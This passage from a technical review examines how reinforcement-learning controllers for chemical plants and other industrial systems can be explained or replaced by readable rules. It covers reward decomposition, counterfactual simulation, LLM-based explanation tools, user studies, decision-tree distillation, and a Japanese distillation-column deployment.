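| Close to 20%: afterwards | 30 | −4 | 0 | 26 |
| Leave at 50%: first ten minutes | 12 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
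| Leave at 50%: afterwards | 33 | −5 | −12 | 16 |

Leaving the valve open earns slightly more for ten minutes and much less afterwards. Without the overheating penalty, leaving it open would be better by 37 to 34, so the reason for closing it is to prevent overheating at least ten minutes later. Knowing this, an operator can leave the valve open if the concentration sensor is faulty and the feed has nearly run out, because the reactor will not overheat.

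Engineers can get these figures by training a critic with a separate output for each objective or period, which usually means retraining the controller. They can also run the finished policy in a simulator and add up each part of the reward separately. The two methods can give different results. For example, if the critic overestimated the danger of overheating during training, its figures would include the penalty that led the actor to close the valve. The simulator would show no overheating, which is a better forecast but does not explain why the controller closed the valve.

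### Simulating what did not happen

A "why not?" question calls for a counterfactual, a comparison with something that did not happen. Saulières uses the term for a change in the input that would have changed the policy's output. For example, the policy might have left the valve at 50% if less than a quarter of the feed had been unreacted. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning.

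The other kind of counterfactual keeps the state and changes the action. A program runs the policy in a simulator from the current state, then runs the simulator again from the same state with the operator's preferred action in place of the policy's. If both runs have the same disturbances, any difference between them comes from the action.

The result of the comparison depends heavily on how long the alternative lasts. In the reactor equation used earlier, with a gain of 3 and no delay, opening the valve 4 points too far for one minute makes the reactor 2 °C too hot. The policy then takes over and the next three errors are −1.2, 0.72 and −0.43 °C, so the alternative looks harmless. Holding the valve 4 points too far open for ten minutes would raise the temperature by 13 °C. The comparison also depends on the simulator's accuracy, and an operator's alternative may lead to states where nobody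 has checked the simulator.

Operators most need such comparisons for emergency actions. *Resilience-based explainable reinforcement learning in chemical process safety*, by Szatmári, Horváth and colleagues (2024), describes a network that decides when to activate a safety measure, such as the diluent injection described earlier. Its reward is resilience, meaning how well the process withstands an upset and recovers. The researchers explain the network's choices with a decision tree and Shapley values, but neither shows whether the reactor would have run away if the network had waited another minute. An operator who suspects a false alarm would want to know that, because a needless injection could spoil the batch.

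### Asking in ordinary English

Most operators lack the expertise to choose among these methods. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system in which language models choose the method and describe the result. They tested it on PC-Gym's simulation of four connected water tanks. Two pumps feed the tanks, the upper two drain into the lower two, and a SAC policy sets the pump voltages to keep the lower levels at their setpoints. Each pump affects both lower levels, so correcting one level can disturb the other. The policy trained for a million 20-second steps, which would take about 231 days on real tanks.

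TalkToAgent consists of five language-model agents with different instructions, all running on GPT-4.1 by default. A coordinator reads the question, picks a tool and fills in settings such as the start time. The tool, an ordinary program, does the calculation. If the tool needs new code, a coder writes it, an evaluator checks that the result matches the request, and a debugger suggests repairs. Finally, an explainer describes the resulting plots in a short paragraph. There are five kinds of question:

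| Example question | Tool |
|---|---|
| Which measurement contributed most to the decision? | SHAP scores |
| What is the controller trying to achieve? | Expected reward, split by objective and time |
| Why not set the pumps to 2.5 and 7.5 volts? | Simulation with fixed voltages |
| Why not act more conservatively? | Simulation with smoothed voltages |
| Why not use an on-off controller? | Simulation with a rule written by the coder |

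For the second question, the coder rewrites the reward function to return the error in each lower tank and the change in pump voltage separately. In one example, the policy first reduced the error in tank 2, though this involved abrupt pump changes, and then reduced both errors together. The question was about the "long run", but this policy gives little weight to distant rewards. Its discount factor is 0.9, so a reward 800 seconds later, when the setpoints next change, counts for about 1.5% as much as an immediate one.

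The fourth question is harder to turn into a simulation because "conservative" is not a number. The coordinator translates it into a smoothing factor $\alpha$, and the tool calculates new voltages from the old ones:

$$a_t^{\text{new}} = a_{t-1}^{\text{new}} + \alpha\,\big(a_t^{\text{old}} - a_{t-1}^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Suppose the pump is at 2.0 volts, the policy requests 4.0 volts at every step, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. The next two values are $2.0 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 2.6$ volts and $2.6 + 0.3 \times 1.4 = 3.02$ volts. A factor above 1 represents aggressive behaviour. With a factor of 1.5, the voltage goes to 5.0, then 3.5, then 4.25. For "opposite" behaviour, a second formula reflects the voltages around their starting value, so with a factor of −1, a request to go from 2.0 to 3.0 volts becomes a request to go from 2.0 to 1.0.

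In this system, "conservative" means slow. An operator of the heated reactor might mean something else by it, such as staying further below 90 °C. If the policy orders the steam valve to close fully from 60%, the same formula with a factor of 0.3 leaves it 21% open after three steps. Like the other output filters discussed earlier, the formula adds a delay, which could make the alternative oscillate.

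Kim and colleagues prepared 90 test questions and ran each of them ten times. GPT-4.1 chose the right tool 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few labelled examples, and 96.6% without them. The smallest model they tried, GPT-4.1 nano, scored 88.7% with examples and 85.0% without. Most of the mistakes involved requests such as "keep the same action", which more than one tool could have handled. Writing new control rules was less reliable. Without the debugger, the coder often repeated the same programming error until it ran out of attempts.

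### What correct tool choice leaves open

Even if the coordinator picks the right tool and the right program runs, the simulator may be inaccurate, the description may not match the plot, and the operator may learn nothing useful from the explanation. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations qualitatively and report no study with operators. The method needs a simulator, and in their tests the same simulator produced the explanations and stood in for the plant, so its forecasts had none of the errors that differences between the simulator and real tanks would cause.

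Kim and colleagues' own examples give reasons for caution. One question was whether reversing the pump actions would stop the level in tank 1 from first moving the wrong way. They report that it helped tank 1 immediately but made the same problem worse in tank 2. But in the full answer printed in their supplement, the language model wrote that the reversal "amplifies the inverse response" and destabilises both levels, omitting the immediate benefit that the question was about. The researchers also corrected an error in their SHAP code after the language model had explained the faulty scores. They say the correction does not affect their main conclusions, but an operator reading the first explanation would have had no way to spot the error.

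A counterfactual comparison can make almost any controller look good if the alternative is poor enough, and the requested on-off rule may have been a poor alternative. It switched pump 1 according to the error in tank 1 and pump 2 according to the error in tank 2. It performed worse than the learned policy, which the explanation described as giving smoother and more stable control. But according to the SHAP scores for the same policy, pump 1 responded mostly to tank 2 and pump 2 to tank 1, so an on-off rule with the pairs crossed might have done much better.

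Operators would probably prefer to compare the policy with the PID controller it replaced. TalkToAgent cannot do this yet, because Kim and colleagues limited its coder to simple rules and instructed it to return an error if someone asks for PID or model predictive control.

### Explanations for lay people

Most experiments on whether explanations of reinforcement learning help people use games and volunteers without technical training. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) divided 124 such volunteers into four groups and had them study an agent in a simple strategy game. One group saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw bars for the predicted rewards of each type (reward decomposition), and one saw both maps and bars. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group without explanations,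 so reward decomposition alone, as in the table for the heated reactor, may not be enough.

Counterfactual states did better in a more recent experiment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) recruited 70 people online and showed them videos of an agent failing to make coffee in a game. The recipes used odd ingredients, such as lava, so that participants could not find the answer by common sense. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

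Everyone saw the video and four snapshots from it. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a generated image of what the scene should have looked like for the agent to choose the right action. The researchers generated these images with a second model, trained on the agent's experience in reverse order to predict a state from the action taken in it and the state that followed. The explanation group found the cause in 64.9% of cases, compared with 26.5% for the control group. The explanation group also reported a lower workload and took about as long per scenario (3.55 minutes against 3.68).

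The task suited this kind of explanation unusually well. Singh and colleagues trained the agents in a world that never changed, so that any change would confuse them. One of the snapshots always showed the moment at which the agent went wrong, so the extra image came close to showing the missing object. In a plant, someone would first have to find the right moment among hours of data, and the cause might be a slow change in several variables at once. The explanation group also trusted the agent more, which is a doubtful benefit because the agent had failed in every scenario they saw.

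### Factory workers, radiologists and air traffic controllers

Experiments with professionals are rarer. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) tested 48 employees of a Siemens electronics factory, who had almost 14 years' experience on average. Each inspected 200 images of circuit boards for defects. All saw a quality score from an AI system, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap of possible defect locations. The AI classified images and did not use reinforcement learning, but the experiment directly measured whether people catch its mistakes. The researchers repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists, who each looked for lung lesions in 50 X-rays.

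| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faultless cases judged correctly and the share of defective ones. The factory workers improved on every measure without taking longer. Without heatmaps, they did worse than the AI alone, which would have scored 95.6%, because they overruled it too often when it was right.

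The radiologists also became more accurate overall, but they overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes when they had an explanation (50.8%, down from 57.7%). Overreliance, in which people accept an explained answer without checking it, would produce this pattern. But the evidence is thin. The AI's accuracy implies only about five wrong predictions in each set of images, so the drop amounts to about a third of an image per radiologist.

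If the difference between the two professions is real, one likely reason is that the workers could check the explanation in seconds by comparing the highlighted spot with an on-screen picture of a faultless board. A process operator who reads that the reactor will overheat in ten minutes is closer to the radiologist's position, because nothing on the screen can confirm the forecast when the operator has to decide.

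*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in the EU-funded MAHALO project in which a system trained partly with reinforcement learning advised working air traffic controllers on how to keep aircraft apart. (The paper gives the number of controllers as 35 in one place and 36 in another.) Each controller saw the advice in three forms: a plain line showing the new course, a diagram of the possible solutions, and the diagram with a written explanation. The advice followed either the controller's own habits, the group's average habits or an optimised solution.

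The form of the advice had no main effect on the controllers' responses. They responded more positively when the advice matched the distance they preferred to keep between aircraft, and the extra information seemed to matter mainly by making this match easier to see. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that explanations are most valuable when the person and the system disagree. They add that controllers short of time may want any workable solution more than an explanation of it.

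The project's report on CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists acceptance, agreement and workload among the measures. Acceptance is hard to interpret because a good explanation of bad advice should make people less likely to follow it. Cocchioni and colleagues themselves warn that more transparency may reduce acceptance.

### Advice in a chemical control room

The experiment closest to process control tested a learned controller's recommendations but did not isolate the effect of explaining them. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. Their 48 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, not operators. All had written procedures on screen, and 25 also had a box with recommendations.

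A probabilistic model of the plant detected the fault and recommended a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A TD3 agent then proposed an exact value, such as 5.6. If the agent's value fell outside the range, the box showed only the range. The box also named the fault and its possible consequences, so participants got some explanation, but always together with the advice.

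In the first scenario, in which the automatic pressure control failed, participants with recommendations took manual control after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 for the others. In the second, in which the nitrogen supply failed, the times were 63 and 267 seconds. The third scenario was more complicated, and the difference was not statistically significant. Overall workload did not differ significantly either, though the group with recommendations reported less frustration. Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe this as a reduction in workload, which seems too strong given the overall score.

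However, participants with recommendations scored significantly lower for situation awareness when the researchers interrupted them with questions about the current and future state of the plant. On a questionnaire after each scenario, the two groups rated their own awareness about equally, so those with recommendations may not have noticed that theirs was lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect that these participants relied on the recommendations, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

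Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, analyse what appears to be the same experiment, with 47 participants, and also warn of overreliance. Their preprint of the paper reports that participants who thought the system's benefits outweighed the extra work also trusted it more and acknowledged more of its suggestions. This correlation does not show whether the trust was justified, and the scenarios did not test whether participants would reject a harmful recommendation.

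Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose adding a "What If" display that would show the likely consequences of following a recommendation, much like the counterfactual simulations in TalkToAgent. The display might restore some of the lost awareness by making operators compare two possible outcomes, but it might also add to what they must read during alarms, and the researchers caution against showing operators too much. A useful test would be to give working plant operators the same recommendations with and without the display, include some harmful ones, and count how many of those the operators reject.

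## Can the network be replaced by rules people can read?

An operator who reads that the heated reactor will overheat in ten minutes has to trust the forecast. With a rule such as "above 85 °C, close the valve to 20%", anyone in the control room can see whether the controller is following it and argue about whether it should. If rules like this could control a process as well as a network does, plants would need attributions and forecasts much less.

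### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. An explanation cannot match a network perfectly, because if it did, it could replace the network. If it agrees with the network 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. For a controller that acts once a minute, that means 144 wrong explanations a day.

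Even an accurate surrogate can be based on different inputs from the policy it imitates, and so explain the policy's actions wrongly. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. In the data, both inputs correlate with race, so a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well from race alone. Similarly, if a policy uses the reactor temperature, a surrogate could imitate it using the jacket temperature, at least until deposits on the jacket changed the relationship between the two. Engineers also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one when something goes wrong.

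Rudin argues that readable models are not necessarily less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful quantities, simple and complex models often predict about equally well. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped more than switching between them, because it exposed problems in the data and false assumptions about the data's origin.

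The argument should apply to process control, since temperatures and pressures are meaningful quantities, but Rudin's cases all concern prediction. A wrong prediction about one power cable doesn't change the data on the next, whereas a controller's error changes the next state it must handle, so small losses of accuracy can build up. A readable controller might therefore perform worse than a network, and one that performs as well might be too long to read. Rudin says a person can keep between five and nine things in mind at once, and Saulières notes that some policies made of logical clauses need so many clauses that they are no longer easy to interpret.

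### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the reactor above 85 °C?", and each path through them ends in an action. Trees are easy to read but hard to train by trial and error. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) tried an older method that retrains a tree at every step. When balancing a pole on a cart, it reached only 104.3 points out of 200 after 200,000 runs. They did much better by training a network first and then training a tree to imitate it, a method called distillation.

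The simplest way to distil a policy is to record the states and actions while the network runs, then fit a decision tree to the record. If the network keeps the heated reactor between 79 and 81 °C, the record only covers that range. When the tree then controls the reactor, a small mistake might let the temperature drift to 84 °C. The record has no examples at that temperature, so the tree's next mistake may be larger.

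Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, collects examples in the states that the tree itself reaches:

1. The network runs the process, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to the record.
3. The tree runs the process. In every state it reaches, the program looks up what the network would have done and adds the answer to the record.
4. The program fits a new tree to the enlarged record and repeats the cycle, then keeps the best tree.

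The program also picks some states more often than others when it fits the tree. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between the value of following the network and the value of the worst possible action. Suppose that at 80 °C the two values are 30 and 29, and that at 88 °C they are 20 and −40. The weights are then 1 and 60, so the tree spends its limited number of questions on the states where a mistake is expensive.

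In the video game Pong, with seven numbers describing the ball and paddle, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) to match the network's perfect score. Without the weights, the same procedure needed 7,967 nodes. On a harder task, making a simulated cheetah run, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

An operator could follow a single decision in a tree of 769 nodes, since no path in the Pong trees had more than 16 questions, but could not keep the whole policy in mind. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER. Some of that size may be avoidable, as *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that smaller trees could perform as well as VIPER's. Another tool, *dtControl2+ε* (2026), lets engineers trade a chosen amount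 of performance for a smaller tree. For trees small enough to read, the choice of copying method may matter little, since *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports that plain copying performs about as well as VIPER at that size.

### How small can the tree be?

Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues (2024), in *Distill2Explain*, fixed the size of the tree in advance, at two or three questions per path. Their controller decides when to charge and discharge a simulated home battery. They made the tree differentiable, so that a program can adjust it by small steps as it would a network. Each question gives a probability instead of a yes or no:

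$$p = \sigma(\beta \cdot x - \phi)$$

Here $x$ is the list of inputs, $\beta$ their weights, $\phi$ a threshold, and $\sigma$ a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1. In the heated reactor, a question with a threshold of 80 °C and a weight of 1 on the temperature gives $p = 0.73$ at 81 °C. If the two leaves set the valve to 20% and 50%, the tree blends these settings to about 28%. After training, the program keeps only the input with the largest weight in each question and follows one branch, so at 81 °C the valve goes to 20%. The tree that runs the process therefore differs slightly from the one the program trained.

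The finished trees contained 10 or 22 numbers, compared with about 4,800 in the network. On average, they performed about 5% worse than the network and 20% to 25% better than a rule typical of home batteries. But training was somewhat unstable. In one of the two price scenarios, three of the five runs did well and two did noticeably worse. Gokhale and colleagues suspect this happens because changing a question near the top of the tree has too much effect on everything below it. A later study, *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), uses trees whose branches can differ in length, so one region of the state space can have more questions than another.

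The loss was larger in a study of automatic gearboxes. In *Explainable reinforcement learning for powertrain control engineering*, Laflamme, Doppler and colleagues (2025) wanted a look-up table, because car makers already use such tables and the industry's safety standard does not account for machine learning. They first tried to learn a table directly, but each entry had to converge separately and someone had to choose the thresholds by hand. They then trained 34 networks with PPO to choose the gear from vehicle speed, engine speed and accelerator position. They sampled each network at 100 values of each input, or a million states per network, and fitted trees of different depths.

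The trees with a depth of about nine or more reliably matched the fuel economy of their networks. Shallower trees sometimes did as well, but their results varied more. Laflamme and colleagues examined the smallest tree that beat the existing gear-shifting logic in the simulator. It had a depth of three and used two thresholds for vehicle speed, four for engine speed and one for the pedal, which gives a table of $3 \times 5 \times 2 = 30$ entries.

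| Controller | Fuel economy (miles per gallon) | Departures from the target speed |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 46.50 | 8 |
| Table from the depth-3 tree | 40.88 | 0 |
| Existing logic | 38.76 | 8 |

The table kept only about 27% of the network's improvement in fuel economy, although it followed the target speed better. It was also selected from many trees based on performance on the same driving cycle used to train the networks. On other cycles, trees of depth three generally used more fuel than the networks and varied more.

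Another way to shrink a tree is to give it fewer inputs. In *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, Stieger (2025) replaced networks for heating and ventilation control with trees and cut the number of sensors by more than 70%, while the reduced model still behaved much like the original. Fewer inputs make a rule easier to read, but removing a sensor can also remove the measurement that would have shown another sensor to be faulty.

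Decision trees suit choices with only a few options, such as selecting a gear or directing factory orders. In *Explainable reinforcement learning in production control of job shop manufacturing system*, Kuhnle, May and colleagues (2022) combined networks with decision trees to derive understandable rules of thumb, and demonstrated the approach on a simulation of a real semiconductor manufacturing system. Their controller manages the flow of orders and does not set temperatures or pressures. A valve opening can take any value, so a tree with one fixed action per leaf has to round it.

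### A good copy that never settles

Rounding can change how the closed loop behaves, even when the copy looks accurate. Take an invented process in which deviations grow by 20% a step without control:

$$x(t+1) = 1.2\,x(t) + u(t)$$

The policy $u = -0.9x$ stabilises it, since each deviation is then 0.3 times the one before. Now replace the policy with a small tree:

| Deviation $x$ | Action of the tree | Action of the original policy |
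|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to −0.2 | +0.45 | +0.72 to +0.18 |
| Between −0.2 and 0.2 | 0 | +0.18 to −0.18 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | −0.45 | −0.18 to −0.72 |

Each leaf outputs the average of the original policy's actions in its range. If deviations are spread evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, the tree accounts for 88% of the variance in those actions.

In closed loop, the original policy reduces a deviation of 0.1 to 0.03 and then 0.009. The tree applies no correction at first, so the deviation grows to 0.12, 0.14, 0.17 and 0.21. The tree then applies −0.45, which overshoots to −0.20, and the deviation moves to 0.21, −0.20, −0.24 and 0.16. It never settles, but it stays within about ±0.24 because the largest deviation the tree leaves uncorrected is 0.2, which grows to 0.24 in one step.

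Testing the tree on states that the original policy visits would make it look even more accurate, almost a perfect copy. That policy soon holds the deviation below 0.01, where its actions are smaller than 0.009 and the tree's are zero, so the two barely differ.

A larger tree with narrower leaves would make the swings smaller but could not stop them. The action is constant within a leaf, so any deviation from a resting point grows by 20% a step, just as it would with no controller. The problem depends on the process. On the heated reactor with its usual feed, keeping the action constant during small deviations is as harmless as the flat stretch in a network's output described earlier.

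In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a TD3 network that balances a pole on a cart into a decision tree with up to seven questions per path. One input combined the pole's angle with its speed of rotation, which a tree would otherwise need many questions to approximate. The tree matched the network's score, keeping the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 tests. But the pole rocked back and forth continually, and the force on the cart switched direction rapidly, whereas the network's force had been smooth. The reward did not measure this difference because it was one point for each step that the pole stayed up. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could cause severe wear on real hardware. They suggest filtering the output, although the delay this adds could make the rocking worse.

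A readable policy still needs closed-loop tests, and researchers have been slow to include them. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposed measures for judging distilled trees but left measures of closed-loop behaviour to future work. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, do rerun the policy after each candidate simplification and measure its total reward and readability. This would catch a simplification that ruins performance, but it would catch constant small swings only if the reward penalised them.

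### Formulas in the leaves

The swings in the example disappear if the middle leaf contains the formula $u = -0.9x$ instead of the constant 0. Any deviation within ±0.2 then shrinks to 30% of its size at each step.

Bastani and colleagues had to do something similar with their pole-balancing controller. Both the network and its tree had perfect scores, but neither was stable, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. Copying the network more accurately would not have helped, so they switched to a classical controller as the teacher and put linear formulas in the tree's leaves. The new tree had one question and two leaves, and they could prove it stable near the upright position, using an approximate model of the cart.

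*Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) applies the idea to a chemical reactor. The teacher is an MPC controller, so again not a network, and it adjusts the inlet flow of a simulated stirred tank to hold a concentration at 0.6. Mitrai solved the MPC problem for 50 starting concentrations and had an optimiser choose the tree's questions and build its formulas from 19 possible terms, such as $x^2$ and $e^x$. This took 3.4 seconds. The resulting tree splits the concentration at 0.48, 0.62 and 0.69 and uses a different formula in each of the four ranges.

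On test data, Mitrai's tree had an average error in the flow of 0.06 litres a minute, compared with 1.87 for a tree of the same depth with constant leaves and 1.27 for a single formula covering the whole range. In closed loop, Mitrai's tree performed about as well as the MPC controller. However, the reactor has only one state variable and one input, and rules for a plant with ten of each would need far more questions or terms.

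The formulas are also less readable than they first appear. Above a concentration of 0.69, the MPC controller simply holds the flow at 75 litres a minute, but the tree computes it as

$$71.983 + 1.088\,e^x - 0.407\,x^2e^x + 0.421\,x\,e^{1/x}$$

This expression comes to 75.00 at concentrations of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so an engineer could replace it with "75", but would have to plot it first to see that. Mitrai attributes the odd form partly to the many equally good solutions available to the optimiser.

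### Searching for a formula without a teacher

Hein, Udluft and Runkler (2017), in *Interpretable Policies for Reinforcement Learning by Genetic Programming*, dispensed with the teacher. Genetic programming is a search method modelled on breeding, and their version works as follows:

1. From recorded operation, a program trains neural networks to predict how the plant responds. These serve as the simulator.
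2. It generates up to 1,000 random formulas from the plant's measurements, constants and basic operations.
3. It runs each formula as a controller in the simulator and adds up the reward.
4. It swaps parts between good formulas, adjusts their constants and adds new random formulas. After 1,000 rounds, it returns the best formula found at each level of complexity.

A policy's complexity is a weighted count of its parts. Each variable, constant, addition or multiplication counts as 1, each division as 2 and each "if" as 5. The reactor policy $u = -3x$ has a complexity of 3. On the Industrial Benchmark, the network that Hein and colleagues used for comparison would have a complexity of 43,617.

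This network did better than the typical formula in the learned simulator, but formulas with a complexity of 11 or more did better than the network on the actual benchmark. Hein and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to exploit errors in the simulator, while the formulas were too simple to do so. The readable policy performed better because it was simple, which makes this result the clearest support for Rudin's position in an industrial control task. However, the result rests on one small network per task, and a network trained on many variants of the simulator might have exploited simulator errors less.

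Hein and colleagues also used genetic programming to copy the network, scoring each formula by how closely it matched the network's actions. On an easy task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the copies did almost as well as the formulas found by direct search. On the Industrial Benchmark, their performance collapsed. Both methods searched for the same kind of formula, so the failure does not show that formulas are too simple for the task. When a formula cannot match the network everywhere, direct search at least favors the errors that reduce the reward least.

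Ten independent searches also produced formulas with a common structure. In all of them, for instance, the change in one of the three inputs depended on the benchmark's external load and on that input's own value two to four steps earlier. Engineers can compare formulas in this way and be suspicious of one that looks different, which they could not do with the weights of ten networks.

Direct search needs a very fast simulator, because one search on the Industrial Benchmark can take ten billion simulated steps (1,000 formulas × 1,000 rounds × 100 starting states × 100 steps per run). Simpler problems need less elaborate rules. *How to Effectively Manage the Energy in Residential Systems* (2026) searches directly for decision trees that manage home energy use. It allows up to 20 questions per tree, but the trees it presents have only zero to four after pruning. A tree with no questions always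 gives the same output. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (2024) tested this kind of tree on real equipment, alongside the two methods named in its title.

A network can also help to find a simple controller that then replaces it. On the same Industrial Benchmark, Gu and colleagues took the parameters their best agent had found and used them in an ordinary tuned PID controller. They report that this combined the agent's performance and efficiency with the reliability of a classical controller. Brandner and Lucia's recipes replace the network only in part, since operators can read the recipe but a network still fills in the numbers.

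### Replacing the network or describing it

Engineers can use a distilled tree to control the plant, or keep the network in control and use the tree to explain it. The same error in the tree has different consequences in each case.

If the tree controls the process, it has to do so well, but it does not have to agree with the network. Engineers can test how well it performs, read its rules and change them. When Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller for a simplified version of Pong, a solver found a flaw that the network did not have. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree to handle this case, and the solver then proved that the controller never loses.

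Laflamme and colleagues found a flaw by reading their table. With the pedal no more than halfway down and the car above about 40 km/h, every entry gives eighth gear except the one for the highest engine speeds, which gives fifth. They suggest changing that entry to eighth and checking that the policy improves. Other faults do not show up in a table, and it became obvious only when they ran the policy that it changed gear far more often than the existing logic. The reward did not penalize frequent gear changes.

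If the network were still choosing the gears and the table only described it, engineers would wrongly conclude from the odd entry that the network shifts down to fifth at high engine speeds. In the test drive, the network stayed in eighth when the tree shifted down. The engineers might spend days looking for a fault in the network when only the table was wrong.

The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose a network on the heated reactor closes the steam valve between 85 and 88 °C but opens it halfway above 88 °C, where it had little training. If only 50 of 10,000 recorded minutes are above 88 °C, a small tree may merge the two ranges into one rule, "above 85 °C, close the valve". The tree would still agree with the network 99.5% of the time, but an operator who relied on it would expect the valve to close above 88 °C, when the network actually opens it. If the tree ran the plant instead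 of the network, the valve would close as the operator expected.

Where such errors fall depends largely on how engineers choose the test states. Recorded operation contains few emergencies. Even sampling, which Laflamme and colleagues used for their three inputs, would put 30% of the samples above 88 °C if the range were 60 to 100 °C. But it would put very few near the setpoint, the same weakness as in the gradient tests on the compressed-air system. It also becomes impossible with many inputs, since 100 values for each of six inputs would make a trillion states. VIPER gives more weight to states where the critic predicts that a bad action would do serious harm, but the critic may be least reliable in those states if training rarely visited them.

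Rudin suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. If the network still controls the process, engineers can check each rule by running the network, as they can with attributions. In the reactor example, testing it on a few readings between 88 and 90 °C would reveal the open valve.

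## Where do learned controllers run, and what limits them there?

The best-known chemical plant where reinforcement learning controls valves is in Yokkaichi, Japan. A distillation column there purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at almost the same temperature. The liquid level has to stay steady, and the column should use as much waste heat and as little steam as possible. Both goals depend mainly on two valves. Engineers had tried to automate them with conventional control and with advanced process control, the industry's name for model-based methods that send setpoints to PID loops. Neither method could handle the sudden temperature changes caused by rain and snow, so operators adjusted both valves by hand.

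Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, began a trial with the plant's owner, JSR, in August 2020. The controller uses an algorithm called factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP) and sets the valve openings itself, with no recipe or PID loop in between. The two companies moved towards live control in stages, which Yokogawa (2022) and an interview with the plant's staff, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, describe:

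1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information, and FKDPP learned a policy on it.
2. They compared the policy's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and then with live data. Veteran operators judged whether its instructions made sense.
3. Operators typed the policy's suggested valve openings into the control system themselves.
4. The policy took over the valves. The plant kept its interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold, and its emergency shutdown, and it had a plan for a malfunction of the AI.

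Training took about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

In the third stage, operators carry out the policy's suggestions but can still refuse any single move. This tests how the column responds to the policy. The second stage can't do this because past data show only how the column responded to the operators' own valve movements, not what it would have done if the policy had opened a valve further.

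The policy then ran the column continuously for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa reports that the product met its specifications and that the staff "basically" only had to monitor. According to the interview, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who feels they must ask first will be slower to switch it off in an emergency.

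### What a year of operation shows

The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials, which had taken over the business from JSR, formally adopted the controller in March 2023. By then it had run for almost a year, through outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller ran without problems and cut steam use and the associated carbon dioxide emissions by 40%.

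That figure comes from the companies themselves. It compares the controller with manual operation and covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam use. Yokogawa doesn't report tonnages or week-to-week variation. Part of the saving may come from automation itself, since an automatic controller can use waste heat more steadily than an operator with other duties. A comparison with a newly designed MPC controller would show how much reinforcement learning added, although the plant's earlier failures with conventional methods suggest that such a controller would not have been easy to build.

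The accounts also differ on which control model ran during the year. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during the shutdown. According to the interview, a new and more stable version went into use in April 2022, after Yokogawa studied how the first one behaved. Both may be true, if the old model would still have worked but the engineers replaced it anyway. In that case, the year was not a test of one fixed policy, so it is weaker evidence of how long a policy lasts as a plant drifts.

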